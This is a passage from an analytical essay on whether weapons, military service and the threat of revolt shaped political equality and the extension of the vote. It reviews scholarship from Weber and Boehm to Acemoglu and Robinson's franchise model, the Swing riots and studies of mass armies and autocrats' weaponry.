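The commoners could also try to buy the expensive weapon together. If every ten households paid for one horse and one suit of armour, 1,000 commoners, one from each household, could field 100 horsemen, as many as the ruler. But those horsemen would have the same advantage over the other 900 commoners that the ruler's men had before.

### Discipline, service and rivalry

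The German sociologist Max Weber thought discipline mattered more than the weapon. In the lectures published as *General Economic History* (1923), he traced democratization to disciplined infantry. Foot soldiers who keep their ranks can beat noble champions who fight for personal glory. A city that wanted such infantry had to arm men outside the nobility, and it gave them political power too. Weber had in mind the citizen infantry of ancient Greece and the guild militias of medieval towns. In *Economy and Society* he added that gunpowder changed warfare only because discipline came with it.

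Weber also asked who owned the equipment. A man who brings his own spear can take it home if he dislikes his orders, while a man who draws a musket from the royal armoury depends on the king much as a factory worker depends on the owner of the machines. The price of a weapon may therefore matter less than who pays for it, because cheap muskets do not arm the people if the ruler buys them and keeps them locked up.

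In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that societies become more equal as a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces or is available to serve. He called this share the military participation ratio. The ratio that produces the strongest army depends on the weapons and the economy, because each extra soldier needs equipment and takes a worker away from the land. This ratio is higher when weapons are cheap, and frequent war pushes states towards it. In Andreski's account, equality also depends on how easily a government can suppress its subjects, so a large army need not bring equality if the government has weapons that the population cannot match.

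Prussia is a difficult case for the simpler form of his argument. By 1740 its king had about 80,000 soldiers and a little over two million subjects, a ratio of nearly 4 per cent and one of the highest in Europe. Many of the soldiers were foreigners, but many Prussian peasants also served, and they remained subject to an absolute monarch and, when they were at home, to their landlords.

Weber and Andreski mostly explain who shares power in a state that already exists. *State-Building in Historical Perspective* (Boix, 2010) outlines a model of how people come to have rulers. It starts with people who are roughly equal and cooperate without any government. Then a new technology makes some of them much more productive than others, and those who fall behind can do better by robbing than by working. The result may be permanent conflict, or a monarchy in which the productive pay the less productive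 for lasting protection. Or the producers may pay for their own defences and govern themselves as a republic, which is stable only if they are fairly similar to one another.

Military technology affects which of these happens, and so does the amount of work people give up to fight. So in this model, the same weapon could support a king in an unequal society and a republic in a more equal one. Boix acknowledges that models of this kind have had little testing, and that researchers have said little about how military technology affects the formation of states. He also points out that the usual models simplify by assuming a single ruler, since a ruler normally depends on a coalition of armed men who have to be able to trust each other. In the example above, the ruler's 100 men could also turn on him.

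Rulers have to fear other states as well as their own subjects. *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), is about how competitive pressure and technology shape the internal organization of states. Anarchy here means that there is no government above the states. If citizen infantry wins wars, a state that refuses to arm its citizens risks conquest by one that does. If expensive specialists win wars, a state that relies on citizen infantry risks conquest by one that pays for specialists. Nobody has to intend the result, because states that choose badly disappear or start copying their rivals.

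Early modern Europe seems to be an example of such pressure. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the cannon forced rulers to raise money and enlarge their armies, and that weaker states merged into stronger ones, reducing some 200 states and cities in 1450 to about 25 by 1830. In Latin America, by contrast, states rarely fought each other and did not develop mass armies or efficient central governments, as Boix reports from the work of Miguel Centeno. But competition selects among states only through wars that threaten their survival. As one reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out, the United States could fail in Iraq and Afghanistan without risking its own existence, so those wars are little evidence of which kind of society lasts.

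### Iron, infantry and the Athenian fleet

Popular histories often arrange weapons and governments in a sequence that pairs bronze with palace kings, iron with citizen soldiers, the stirrup with knights, pikes and guns with rebellious commoners, and the mass-produced rifle with voters.

The early part of the sequence depends on where metals are found. Bronze needs tin, which few places have, so a palace that controlled the tin trade could control the supply of weapons. Iron ore is common, and the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe argued that cheap iron gave ordinary people tools and weapons that only the rich had been able to afford. Yet the kings of Assyria used iron-armed troops to build one of the most feared empires of the ancient world. Greeks had been making iron weapons for about 500 years before Athens adopted its first democratic reforms in 508 BC, so if iron made democracy possible,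 it did so very slowly and in very few places.

Readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* disagreed about whether Athenian democracy came from the city's heavy infantry or its rowers. A passage from Aristotle's *Politics*, quoted by Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019) in *Zoon politikon*, supports the case for the rowers. Aristotle says that land suited to cavalry tends to produce a strong oligarchy, because only the rich can keep horses. Heavy infantry also favours oligarchy, because that service suits the rich better than the poor. Only light-armed troops and the navy are "wholly democratic", he says, and an oligarchy that recruits light troops from the lower classes is raising a power against itself.

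The dates partly support him. The reforms of 508 came about 25 years before Athens built its great fleet, so the rowers cannot explain them, though citizen infantry might. But Athens became more democratic after the fleet helped to defeat Persia in 480. In about 462 reformers took away most of the old aristocratic council's powers, and soon afterwards the city began to pay jurors so that poor men could afford to serve. A fleet of 200 triremes needed some 34,000 rowers, so the city could hardly do without its poorer citizens. Even the Old Oligarch, an anonymous Athenian who despised the democracy, conceded that it was fair for the poor to have more because they rowed the ships.

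The same weapons did not have the same effect elsewhere. Phoenician crews rowed for the Persian king but got no vote. Corinth had a strong navy but was an oligarchy. Sparta had the best heavy infantry in Greece, and its citizens were fairly equal among themselves, but they lived off the labour of the helots, a much larger population of serfs whom they kept down by terror. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* notes that even Athens gave political rights to only about 10 to 20 per cent of its residents. Resident foreigners and slaves also rowed in its ships. In 406 BC, however, Athens was so short of crews that it promised freedom to slaves who would row, and it kept the promise after they helped win the battle of Arginusae.

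### The stirrup and the knight

The best-known argument about a single military invention is that the stirrup created feudalism. The American historian Lynn White Jr. made it in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). A rider without stirrups who strikes at full gallop with a lance tucked under his arm risks pushing himself off the back of his horse. With stirrups and a high saddle, he can put the weight of horse and man behind the blow. White thought that the stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century, and that their leader Charles Martel saw what it could do. But equipping one such horseman cost, by White's estimate, about twenty oxen, or the plough teams of at least ten peasant families. In White's account, Martel therefore seized land from the Church and granted it to men who would fight for him on horseback, and they became a class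 of armed landlords who ruled over the peasants who fed them.

Historians attacked almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused him of technical determinism in a scathing 1963 review. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Frankish armies of the period relied mainly on infantry and spent much of their time on sieges, in which a lance charge is useless. He added that archaeologists had found few stirrups in Frankish graves from Martel's time. The Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries after Martel, shows many Norman horsemen throwing their spears or stabbing overarm. Chinese and steppe riders had used stirrups centuries before the Franks without developing the same social order.

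The argument from the cost of a knight's equipment withstands these objections better than the argument from the stirrup. Nobody doubts that by the twelfth century a mounted warrior's horses and armour cost far more than a peasant could pay, or that such warriors dominated much of the countryside. But these facts don't show whether lords ruled because only they could afford to fight on horseback, or could afford it because they already ruled and took a share of the harvest. Both could be true, in which case expensive weapons helped to preserve an inequality that had begun for other reasons.

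### Gunpowder and absolute kings

Foot soldiers began to beat knights well before guns mattered much. In 1302 the town militias of Flanders destroyed a French army of horsemen at Courtrai. Swiss peasants and townsmen defeated their Habsburg overlords several times in the next hundred years, and their cantons governed themselves. Of the cases in this sequence, Switzerland is probably the best example of commoners who won a war with cheap weapons and kept political power. But the pike worked just as well for rulers who could pay the men carrying it. In the following centuries, Swiss pikemen hired themselves out to the kings of France and to the popes, and Spain's kings built the most admired infantry in Europe, armed with pikes and guns.

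Europeans had cannon by the 1320s and were using handguns in large numbers by about 1500, but most European men did not get the vote until the nineteenth or twentieth century. A defender of the premise has to explain this delay, and the explanation probably begins with the fact that a war costs far more than a gun.

Kings could afford siege artillery and most of their nobles could not, so cannon tended to strengthen central governments against nobles in castles. Engineers responded by building fortresses with low, thick walls and angled bastions, a style known as the *trace italienne*. Geoffrey Parker argued in *The Military Revolution* (1988) that these fortresses made sieges longer and required much larger armies. He had earlier estimated that the forces paid by some European states grew about tenfold between 1530 and 1710. A musket was fairly cheap, but only a government with regular taxes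 could pay for tens of thousands of soldiers and their cannon, fortresses and food.

The early handgun was also a poor weapon for a man on his own. It was slow to load and inaccurate, and gunners needed pikemen to protect them from cavalry. Its value came from drill, with ranks of men loading and firing in turn, and few groups other than governments could keep enough men together to train them. In the terms of the worked example, an untrained villager with a musket was worth less than one of the king's musketeers, even with an identical gun.

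The German peasants who rose against their lords in 1525 were numerous and far better armed than any earlier generation of rebels, with pikes, some firearms and even some cannon. But most of them lacked a common command and experienced officers. They fought in separate regional bands, many of which hoped to negotiate, and the princes' armies defeated them one after another, much as the ruler in the example defeats the villages. Historians' estimates of the dead run as high as 100,000.

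In *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), the political scientist Brian Downing argued that the new warfare threatened political freedom. Medieval Europe already had parliaments, town charters and legal limits on kings. Rulers who had to raise huge armies from their own population destroyed many of these institutions, and Prussia was his clearest case. The countries that kept them were able to demand less of their own people. The sea protected England. The Dutch had trade, allies and land they could flood, while Sweden fought much of the Thirty Years' War on German soil and at German expense. Poland kept its constitution but did not build an army to match its neighbours', and by 1795 they had divided the whole country among themselves.

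Tilly made a similar argument about money. Regions rich in capital, such as the Dutch cities, could hire soldiers and borrow from their own merchants, and they tended to keep their medieval constitutions until Napoleon's time. Regions with less capital relied on coercion and became absolutist. Boix finds this fairly compelling but objects that coercion is a way of making people comply, not something a ruler possesses like money. England, which Tilly counts as rich in both capital and coercion, also fits awkwardly. Other scholars doubt that weapons came first. The medievalist Joseph Strayer traced the modern state to officials and institutions that, as Boix notes, were developing before gunpowder mattered. Hendrik Spruyt argued that a state's ability to fight depends on how well its institutions already work.

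Gintis and colleagues accept that cannon helped to build hierarchies, but they date the military basis of modern democracy much later. In their account, infantry remained too vulnerable to artillery until hand-held weapons became accurate and quick to fire, and by the early twentieth century unskilled men with rifles were superior to any mounted force. This would explain why there was no democracy by 1500, but it fits later dates poorly. The French Republic raised its mass army in 1793 with smoothbore muskets, and most American states had given the vote to nearly all white men before breech-loading rifles became standard in the 1860s. Prussia adopted a breech-loading rifle in the 1840s, earlier than any other major power, but until 1918 it kept an electoral system that weighted votes by taxes paid. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected parliament until 1906.

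So good rifles and mass conscription could coexist with autocracy for decades. The dates don't show whether rulers who depended on such armies eventually had to share power with them, which would require a bargain between rulers and soldiers as well as good rifles.

### Weapons before farming

The most ambitious version of the premise concerns a time before metal, farming or states. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2015), in *Zoon politikon*, argued that lethal weapons made it possible to overthrow dominant males, which is where Cofnas's history of morality begins. Chimpanzee males form alliances, but rank still depends heavily on fighting ability, and a big male is very hard to kill. The primatologist Richard Wrangham described several cases in which three or four chimpanzees attacked another male for twenty minutes without killing him. A chimpanzee attacked in his sleep wakes up and fights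 back, but a spear can kill a sleeping man before he can defend himself.

The argument borrows heavily from the anthropologist James Woodburn, who studied hunter-gatherers with few possessions and little stored food. Their hunting weapons can kill people as easily as game, and nobody can guard against ambush all the time. Woodburn wrote that every man, however weak or cowardly, has "the means to kill secretly anyone perceived as a threat". He thought this worked directly to keep men equal, since having wealth or power is dangerous for people who cannot protect themselves. His ethnographic evidence supports Hobbes's idea of equality of strength, though only among men, who carry the weapons.

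Christopher Boehm, who co-wrote the article, supplied more of the evidence. He found detailed studies of 339 hunter-gatherer societies, judged 150 of them similar enough to the societies of the last Ice Age to be useful, and coded first 50 and later 65. In these societies he found what he calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the rest of the group jointly controls anyone who tries to dominate it. They gossip about a bully, warn him and shun him. If that fails, they may appoint someone to kill him, usually one of his close relatives. Leaders in such a group cannot give orders, so they have to persuade people. Gintis and colleagues think this favoured language and intelligence over many generations.

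In the same account, the equality ended for reasons that had little to do with weapons. Once people could accumulate wealth, a would-be ruler could pay allies and guards to protect him from the spears. This made hierarchy possible again, although the authors stress that wealth was only a precondition and that states appeared long after settled farming. If they are right, the price of protection matters as much as the price of weapons, and a society can become much less equal while everyone's weapons stay the same.

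In *Uniquely Human?*, a reply in the same journal, Pruetz (2015) found the argument provocative but warned that critics might see it as another "just so" story, a plausible tale about evolution that nobody can check. She wrote that the argument rests on several levels of inference from the control of fire onwards. Wooden weapons rarely survive, and fossils don't show who gave orders to whom.

Wrangham himself makes the most detailed objections. He wants to explain why *Homo sapiens* became less prone to hot-tempered aggression than other human species, a change he dates to roughly 300,000 years ago based on features such as shorter faces and smaller teeth. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, accepts that weapons would have made it easier to kill a tyrant. But he thinks weapons came too early to explain the change, because he dates throwing spears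 from Schöningen, Germany, to at least 400,000 years ago. Other human species also had weapons but did not change in the same way. A group also doesn't need weapons to kill one of its members, since wolves and lions do it without them, and people can drown a man or throw him off a cliff.

Wrangham thinks only humans can plan the killing together. One man has to find out whether another shares his hatred of the bully, then agree with him on a time and place, and chimpanzees cannot do this. He therefore attributes the change to language, which allowed weaker men to conspire. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, adds that no known improvement in weapons coincides with the change, since the earliest evidence of arrows is only 60,000 to 70,000 years old. He admits that nobody knows how often people executed bullies in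 the distant past.

The dating is less secure than this suggests. In 2025 Jarod Hutson and colleagues estimated that the Schöningen spears are only about 200,000 years old. This removes Wrangham's best example, though a wooden spear tip from Clacton in England is still dated to about 400,000 years ago. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm want to explain how groups came to control their leaders, perhaps in several human species, and they too rely on coalitions. Wrangham wants to explain something found only in our species. The ruler's 1,000 commoners need both weapons and language. A spear lets a man kill a tyrant with little immediate risk, and language helps him make sure that the tyrant's friends won't kill him the next day.

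Other critics doubt that early humans were so equal. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, challenge the common assumption that everyone lived in small, mobile, egalitarian bands until about 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. They argue that recent hunter-gatherers are a limited guide to the past and that foraging societies have varied widely. If they are right, some of the equality Boehm found may come from his decision to study only the societies he considered typical of the Ice Age.

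Archaeologists have also found signs of social rank from between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago. Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the 'childhood of man'*, suggest that some hunter-gatherers deliberately alternated between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. That would be hard to explain with any theory based on weapons, because the same people presumably carried the same spears all year.

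### Opening a door

Explaining a form of government directly by a weapon is a kind of technological determinism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form, in which technology develops by its own logic and determines social change, from a weaker one, in which society can influence technology but technology is still the main cause of change. Quigley's theory is closer to the weaker form. Popular accounts that run from bronze to the rifle are often of the strong form.

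The military historian Alex Roland wrote *War and Technology* (2016) partly to argue against determinism. As Jedlička summarises it, Roland thinks that a new technology opens a door and that people decide whether to go through it. People choose both whether to invent something and whether to adopt it, and those who want a technology can pay others to invent it. Lynn White, despite his reputation as a determinist, had used the same image in his book on the stirrup. He wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", and gave the example of the Anglo-Saxons, who had stirrups but still got off their horses to fight at Hastings in 1066.

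They lost, and this is the main difficulty with Roland's view. A people may be free to ignore a new weapon, but they may not survive if their neighbours adopt it. In a 2015 article on technological determinism, Dafoe argued that military and economic competition can hold societies to a fairly narrow path over the long run, even though individual inventors and rulers have real choices. Poland's nobles, for example, chose liberty over a large standing army, and neighbouring states later divided the country among themselves.

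Still, competition requires only that a state be able to defend itself, and different kinds of states could do that with the same weapons. The British and Prussian armies that defeated Napoleon at Waterloo in 1815 both relied on smoothbore muskets. Britain's government answered to a parliament, although few British soldiers could vote, while Prussia's king ruled without a national parliament.

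## How fear of revolt and the need for soldiers may win the vote

In 1815 most European men could not vote, and by 1920 most could. Since poor voters can tax the rich, it is puzzling that the rich men who controlled parliaments agreed to this. According to the coercion claim, they agreed because they feared poorer men or needed them as soldiers. The vote is probably the easiest concession to test the claim on, because there are good records of when each country extended it and of the riots, wars and armies that came before.

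The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution. To make this argument, they must explain both when a revolt is worth the trouble and why frightened rulers would give away votes when they could hand out money instead.

### When revolt pays

In *Institutional Change and Democratization*, Acemoglu (2019) sets out a simple version of the model for MIT students. A small rich elite governs a poor majority and receives a share θ of national income. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the country's output. The poor then divide what is left, and the rich get nothing.

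If the rich offer no help, the poor have a share 1 − θ of national income without a revolt and 1 − μ after one. They gain by revolting if

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Suppose that national income is 100 and θ is 0.5, so the poor have 50. If μ is 0.3, a revolt leaves them with 70 and they gain by revolting, but if μ is 0.7, it leaves them with only 30 and they do better to put up with the rich, however unfair the division is. Rulers of a fairly equal country may therefore have little to fear from a revolt, because the rich hold too little to be worth seizing.

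Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rebels share the gains only with people who took part, so nobody in the model profits by staying at home while others revolt. The model accounts for the difficulty of organizing through μ. In most periods the poor are too disorganized to revolt, which the model represents by setting μ at 1, so that a revolt would leave nothing to share. Occasionally, perhaps after a lost war or in a slump, they manage to organize and μ falls, making the threat of revolt real but temporary.

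### Gifts, votes and repression

A frightened ruler's easiest response is usually to raise taxes on the rich for a while and give the money to the poor. But the poor know he will stop when the danger has passed. This is a commitment problem, in which people don't believe a ruler's promise of future concessions because he can break it later. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's Nobel prize in economics, gave this problem as a reason why harmful institutions often last so long.

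The numbers above can show why the problem matters. Suppose each period is a decade and a threat arises in one decade out of five. The poor care half as much about each decade as about the one before it. The highest tax the rich cannot dodge would move 25 of their 50 to the poor.

Now suppose that μ has fallen to 0.3, so a revolt would give the poor 70 in every decade. The rulers offer 25 immediately, but everyone expects them to pay again only when there is another threat, which happens in a fifth of later decades. The poor give as much weight to the present decade as to all later decades combined, so the payments cover 60 per cent of the total weight (half, plus a fifth of the other half) and are worth an average of 15 a decade. Added to the 50 they already have, that gives them 65, which is less than 70, so they revolt.

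If the rulers extend the vote instead, the poor will be the majority and can take 25 in every decade, whether or not they can threaten a revolt. They then have 75, more than the 70 they would get from a revolt, so they don't revolt. The vote works because it turns the poor's temporary power into power they can expect to keep.

Rulers could promise to keep paying the poor in quiet decades, on the understanding that the poor will revolt at the next opportunity if the payments stop. Acemoglu shows that this would let rulers promise more, but it may still not be enough, because the next opportunity may be far off and rulers care less about distant dangers.

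In the model, if threats of revolt come often enough, promises of gifts become believable and the poor don't need the vote. This happens once the threat arises in at least six decades out of ten in the example. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state under Bismarck, while Britain and France extended the vote. The German case doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because men over 25 could vote for the imperial parliament from 1871, a decade before the welfare laws. But that parliament could not appoint ministers, so the government did not have to answer to the workers who voted.

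Rulers can also put down opposition by force. The cost of repression is what they lose in money, lives and loyalty when they do so. The lecture uses a simple form of this cost, in which repression always works but takes a share κ of everyone's income while it lasts. The vote costs the rich 25 in every decade. If they look ahead in the same way as the poor, repression costs them 60 per cent of 50κ, or 30κ, because they need it only when there is a threat. Repression is therefore cheaper than the vote unless κ is more than about 0.83, so the rich would prefer to share power only if repression took more than about five-sixths of their income during the unrest.

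The exact figure depends on the numbers used, but the reason for it applies generally. The rich lose something permanently when they grant the vote, but only now and then when they resort to a massacre. A model in which repression never fails makes democracy look harder to explain than it probably was, since real rulers worried that their soldiers would refuse to fire or that a revolt might succeed anyway.

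Greater inequality makes revolt more worthwhile for the poor, but it also makes the rich more willing to repress, because poor voters would tax them more heavily. Acemoglu concludes that democracy should emerge mainly in societies with moderate inequality. He cites apartheid South Africa as a regime that survived by repression, and Singapore as one that has stayed undemocratic with little repression.

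These equations have no term for weapons, which can matter only by changing how often the poor pose a threat, how much a revolt would destroy and how much repression costs. Repression may cost more if the poor have rifles and less if the ruler's men do, so the model supports the coercion claim only if weapons spread faster among the poor.

### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that the aim of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson quote him and find similar fears behind most of the other reforms they examine. Crowds rioted in Hyde Park the year before the Reform Act of 1867. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848. Sweden's Conservatives conceded electoral reform in November 1918, when workers were protesting and revolutions had broken out in Russia and Germany.

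This evidence is suggestive, but nineteenth-century Europe had so many riots that a historian can find one before almost any reform. Acemoglu and Robinson's own list of unrest before 1832 goes back to the Luddites of 1811. After the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, when cavalry charged a pro-reform crowd in Manchester, Parliament passed harsher laws against meetings and newspapers and did not extend the vote.

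Politicians also had other motives. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli may have hoped that the new voters would support his party out of gratitude. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because his Act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns, where his party was weak, and by only 45 per cent in the counties, where it was strong. The Conservatives lost the next election, though Acemoglu and Robinson admit this doesn't prove that Disraeli expected to lose. They think both parties expected reform and each wanted to write it. They also accept that changing values played a larger part in giving women the vote.

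The most careful test is about the reform of 1832. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The riots began in August 1830, peaked in November and ended in spring 1831. Almost all of them happened between two general elections. The second election was in effect a referendum on Grey's reform bill, which the Commons had passed in March by 302 votes to 301. If fear of revolt made the elite favour reform, places near the riots should have swung further towards the Whigs and Radicals, who supported the bill.

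Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, finding an average of 9.5. Each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, after allowing for each constituency's earlier voting, its type of franchise, its trades and how far a local patron controlled it.

The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots, based on an estimate of 0.47 points per riot. That seems too high, since 9.5 riots would then account for about 4.5 points, or a third of the increase. Their other methods gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, though its direction is the same under every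 method.

Several checks suggest that the result is not a coincidence. The riots do not predict how constituencies voted in 1830, before most of the riots had happened, so the labourers were not simply rioting in places that already favoured reform. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which suggests that voters reacted to unrest they saw rather than unrest they read about. The unrest spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, where it started. Aidt and Franck could therefore use walking time from Sevenoaks to isolate differences in rioting that were unrelated to local politics, and they still found an effect.

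This is good evidence that fear helped to bring about a major reform. But it fits the theory less well than it first appears to, because the rioters gained nothing from the reform. The Whigs sent troops against the farm labourers, who still had no vote after the 1832 Act. The Act raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, and the new voters were mostly middle-class people with property.

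Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives rulers no reason to extend the vote only partway. They say in a footnote that an extension that leaves the poor in a minority would have no value as a commitment. Aidt and Franck suggest that the voters hoped to break any link between radical politicians and the rural and urban poor. If so, the threat of revolt won rights for people who might have led one, while the labourers who had made the threat had to wait until 1884.

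The rioters' main weapon was fire, so they also did not need guns. Any labourer could have burned his landlord's hay in 1530. The fires of 1830 seem to have mattered because so many labourers set them at the same time, in the same months as revolutions in France and Belgium.

Later work by Aidt and Franck makes fear look less important. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), they analysed how members of the Commons voted in March 1831. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part, and that some members voted for the bill out of expedience, especially if their counties would gain seats.

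Revolutions in other countries can also frighten governments. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen used this kind of contagion to study extensions of the vote across Europe. In his lecture, Acemoglu discusses their method and what could go wrong with it. One obvious problem is that a revolution in a neighbouring country spreads ideas as well as fear. Acemoglu says that some of the overall evidence is consistent with the theory, "but much remains to be done".

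### Votes for soldiers

A ruler who doesn't fear revolt may still need his subjects as soldiers. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and endogenous democracy*, start from the fact that many countries extended the vote during or soon after major wars. A government can conscript men more easily than it can make them fight hard. In Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, a mass army (hundreds of thousands or more ordinary citizens, usually conscripts) is effective only if the soldiers have something to gain from winning. An oligarchy that needs such an army may therefore do better to share power.

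The commitment problem also applies here, because soldiers fight first and collect their reward afterwards. In April 1917 the German emperor promised to reform Prussia's unequal voting system once the war was over. The lower house of the Prussian parliament rejected equal votes in May 1918, while the war was still going on, and Prussians got them only through the revolution that November.

Britain's Representation of the People Act is a better example of a bargain. Parliament passed it in February 1918, when the army was badly short of men. It gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to men of 19 and 20 who had served in the war. It also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years, which strongly suggests that Parliament saw the vote partly as a reward for service.

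If rulers traded votes for soldiers, it matters when they began to need large armies. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They looked for sudden changes at three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, when France first made serious use of railways in a war; and 1970, around when cruise missiles were becoming practical. Armies became much larger after 1859, in absolute numbers and as a share of the population, and shrank after 1970. They showed no clear change across the great powers after 1789, even though historians often credit the Revolution with inventing the nation in arms.

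Onorato and colleagues argue that railways made mass armies possible by keeping them supplied. Soldiers could walk to a battle, but before railways they mostly had to eat what they found on the way. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed still. Trains could feed millions of men, which let a state put up to a tenth of its people in uniform. Countries with more kilometres of track mobilized more soldiers, though this could be because governments that wanted big armies built more railways. In response, Onorato and colleagues cite research by Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalize railways and influence their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them.

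This changes the coercion claim, because if ordinary men became indispensable when trains could feed them, the rifle was only part of the reason. It also explains why, in the previous period, two centuries of cheap muskets did so little for the men who carried them. In the study, literacy, used as a rough measure of nationalism, did not by itself go with larger armies, but it strengthened the effect of railways. Men who felt loyal to a nation may have been more willing to fight for it, but before the railway no government could have kept millions of them supplied.

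However, the study measures armies, not votes, so it cannot show that soldiers received anything in return. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues looked for that connection directly in *Martial Origins of Democracy*. They found that conscription was related to extensions of the vote, but not to democratization in other respects. Military service may therefore have helped decide who could vote without making governments more accountable in other ways, roughly as happened in Bismarck's Germany.

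Military service also can't explain the earlier extensions of the vote. Britain passed the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884 when its army was small and made up of volunteers. France gave all men the vote in 1848, before railways made armies of millions possible. Fear of revolt is a more plausible cause of some of these reforms, while the need for soldiers more plausibly explains those around the First World War. A defender of the coercion claim can use both explanations, but has to test each against the dates of the reforms it is meant to explain.

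### Weapons in the hands of rulers

The studies so far are about people gaining leverage over their rulers, but *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) examines what happens when rulers get better weapons. Hariri and Wingender traced the spread of 29 military technologies, including small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, attack aircraft and combat helicopters, through all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. They found that these weapons spread from western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did. As a result, a poor dictatorship today can have weapons only a few decades old while its economy is, in some respects, behind that of western Europe two centuries ago.

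Autocracies with the most advanced weapons were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in any given year than those with the least advanced. This difference adds up over time. If autocracies with the least advanced weapons had a 2 per cent chance each year, about 45 per cent of them would become democratic within 30 years. At 0.7 per cent a year, about 19 per cent of those with the most advanced weapons would.

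Dictators who expect trouble may buy more weapons, so in a simple comparison the effect of unrest could look like the effect of arms. Hariri and Wingender therefore predicted each country's weapons from those adopted by other countries, giving more weight to nearby ones. According to a research summary in Scientia, the arms trade follows geographical patterns beyond any one government's control. A country with well-armed neighbours is likely to get tanks early whether or not its own people are restless.

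Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, repeated Hariri and Wingender's analysis. They gave newer weapons more weight and then left out one country, decade or region at a time, and the main results held up. They were less sure about the method of predicting a country's weapons from its neighbours', which works only if neighbours' weapons affect democracy solely through the country's own weapons. Hariri and Wingender had found no link between these predictions and wealth, trade or war, but when Sen and colleagues tested this by reshuffling the data, all of those links looked statistically significant, so trade or war might account for some of the effect. They stress that limited computing power forced them to use a simplified test.

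According to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, uprisings contributed to two out of three successful transitions to democracy in the period. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account, and the finding about weapons fits their idea that rulers repress when they can do so easily. Wingender also points to states' historical need for soldiers and money. In the West, he says, military technology advanced alongside the economy, and states that wanted to fight wars had to tax their citizens, who asked for the vote in return. Modern autocrats can buy weapons without developing their economies or granting the vote in exchange for taxes.

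If the finding is right, it supports the first half of the coercion claim, that the distribution of force affects people's rights, but undermines the second half, that the spread of weapons improves those rights. Weapons have spread very widely among governments since 1820, and on balance this has made democracy less likely. Hariri and Wingender also find that economic development, one of the main rival explanations, makes democracy more likely.

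### Guns in private hands

Some defenders of private gun ownership expect it to protect democracy. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports little correlation across countries between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libya had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but its rebels still needed help from NATO air power to overthrow Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011. According to the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, Yemen, which is not a democracy, had about 53 civilian guns per 100 people in 2017, while Japan, a democracy, had fewer than one.

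This kind of comparison is a weak test. People buy guns where the state can't protect them, and such places often lack democracy for other reasons. Ownership today is also poor evidence of who had guns when a country first extended the vote. But if private guns strongly affected democracy, the comparison should show some sign of it, and people who believe in the effect have not produced a better test.

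Their most reasonable reply is that armed citizens don't have to be able to win, only to make repression damaging enough to the government that it prefers a compromise. κ has this role in Acemoglu's model, and the argument could be true in some countries. But it is hard to see why it would depend mainly on household guns, since arson, barricades and mutinies have also made repression damaging to governments.

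von Knebel concludes that fear of being overthrown or killed probably was not the driving force behind modern democracy, and he gives more weight to the need for soldiers. On the first point he goes further than the evidence about guns allows. The Swing labourers frightened voters without having many guns, so a weak link between guns and democracy does not tell us much about the effect of fear.

### Keeping the vote

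In their 2000 article, Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that once the rich had extended the vote, they could not take it back, because political parties would form and make it hard to exclude people again. But in France, the crowds that had frightened the elite in the 1848 revolution did not stop a conservative parliament from taking the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, or Louis Napoleon from seizing power the following year.

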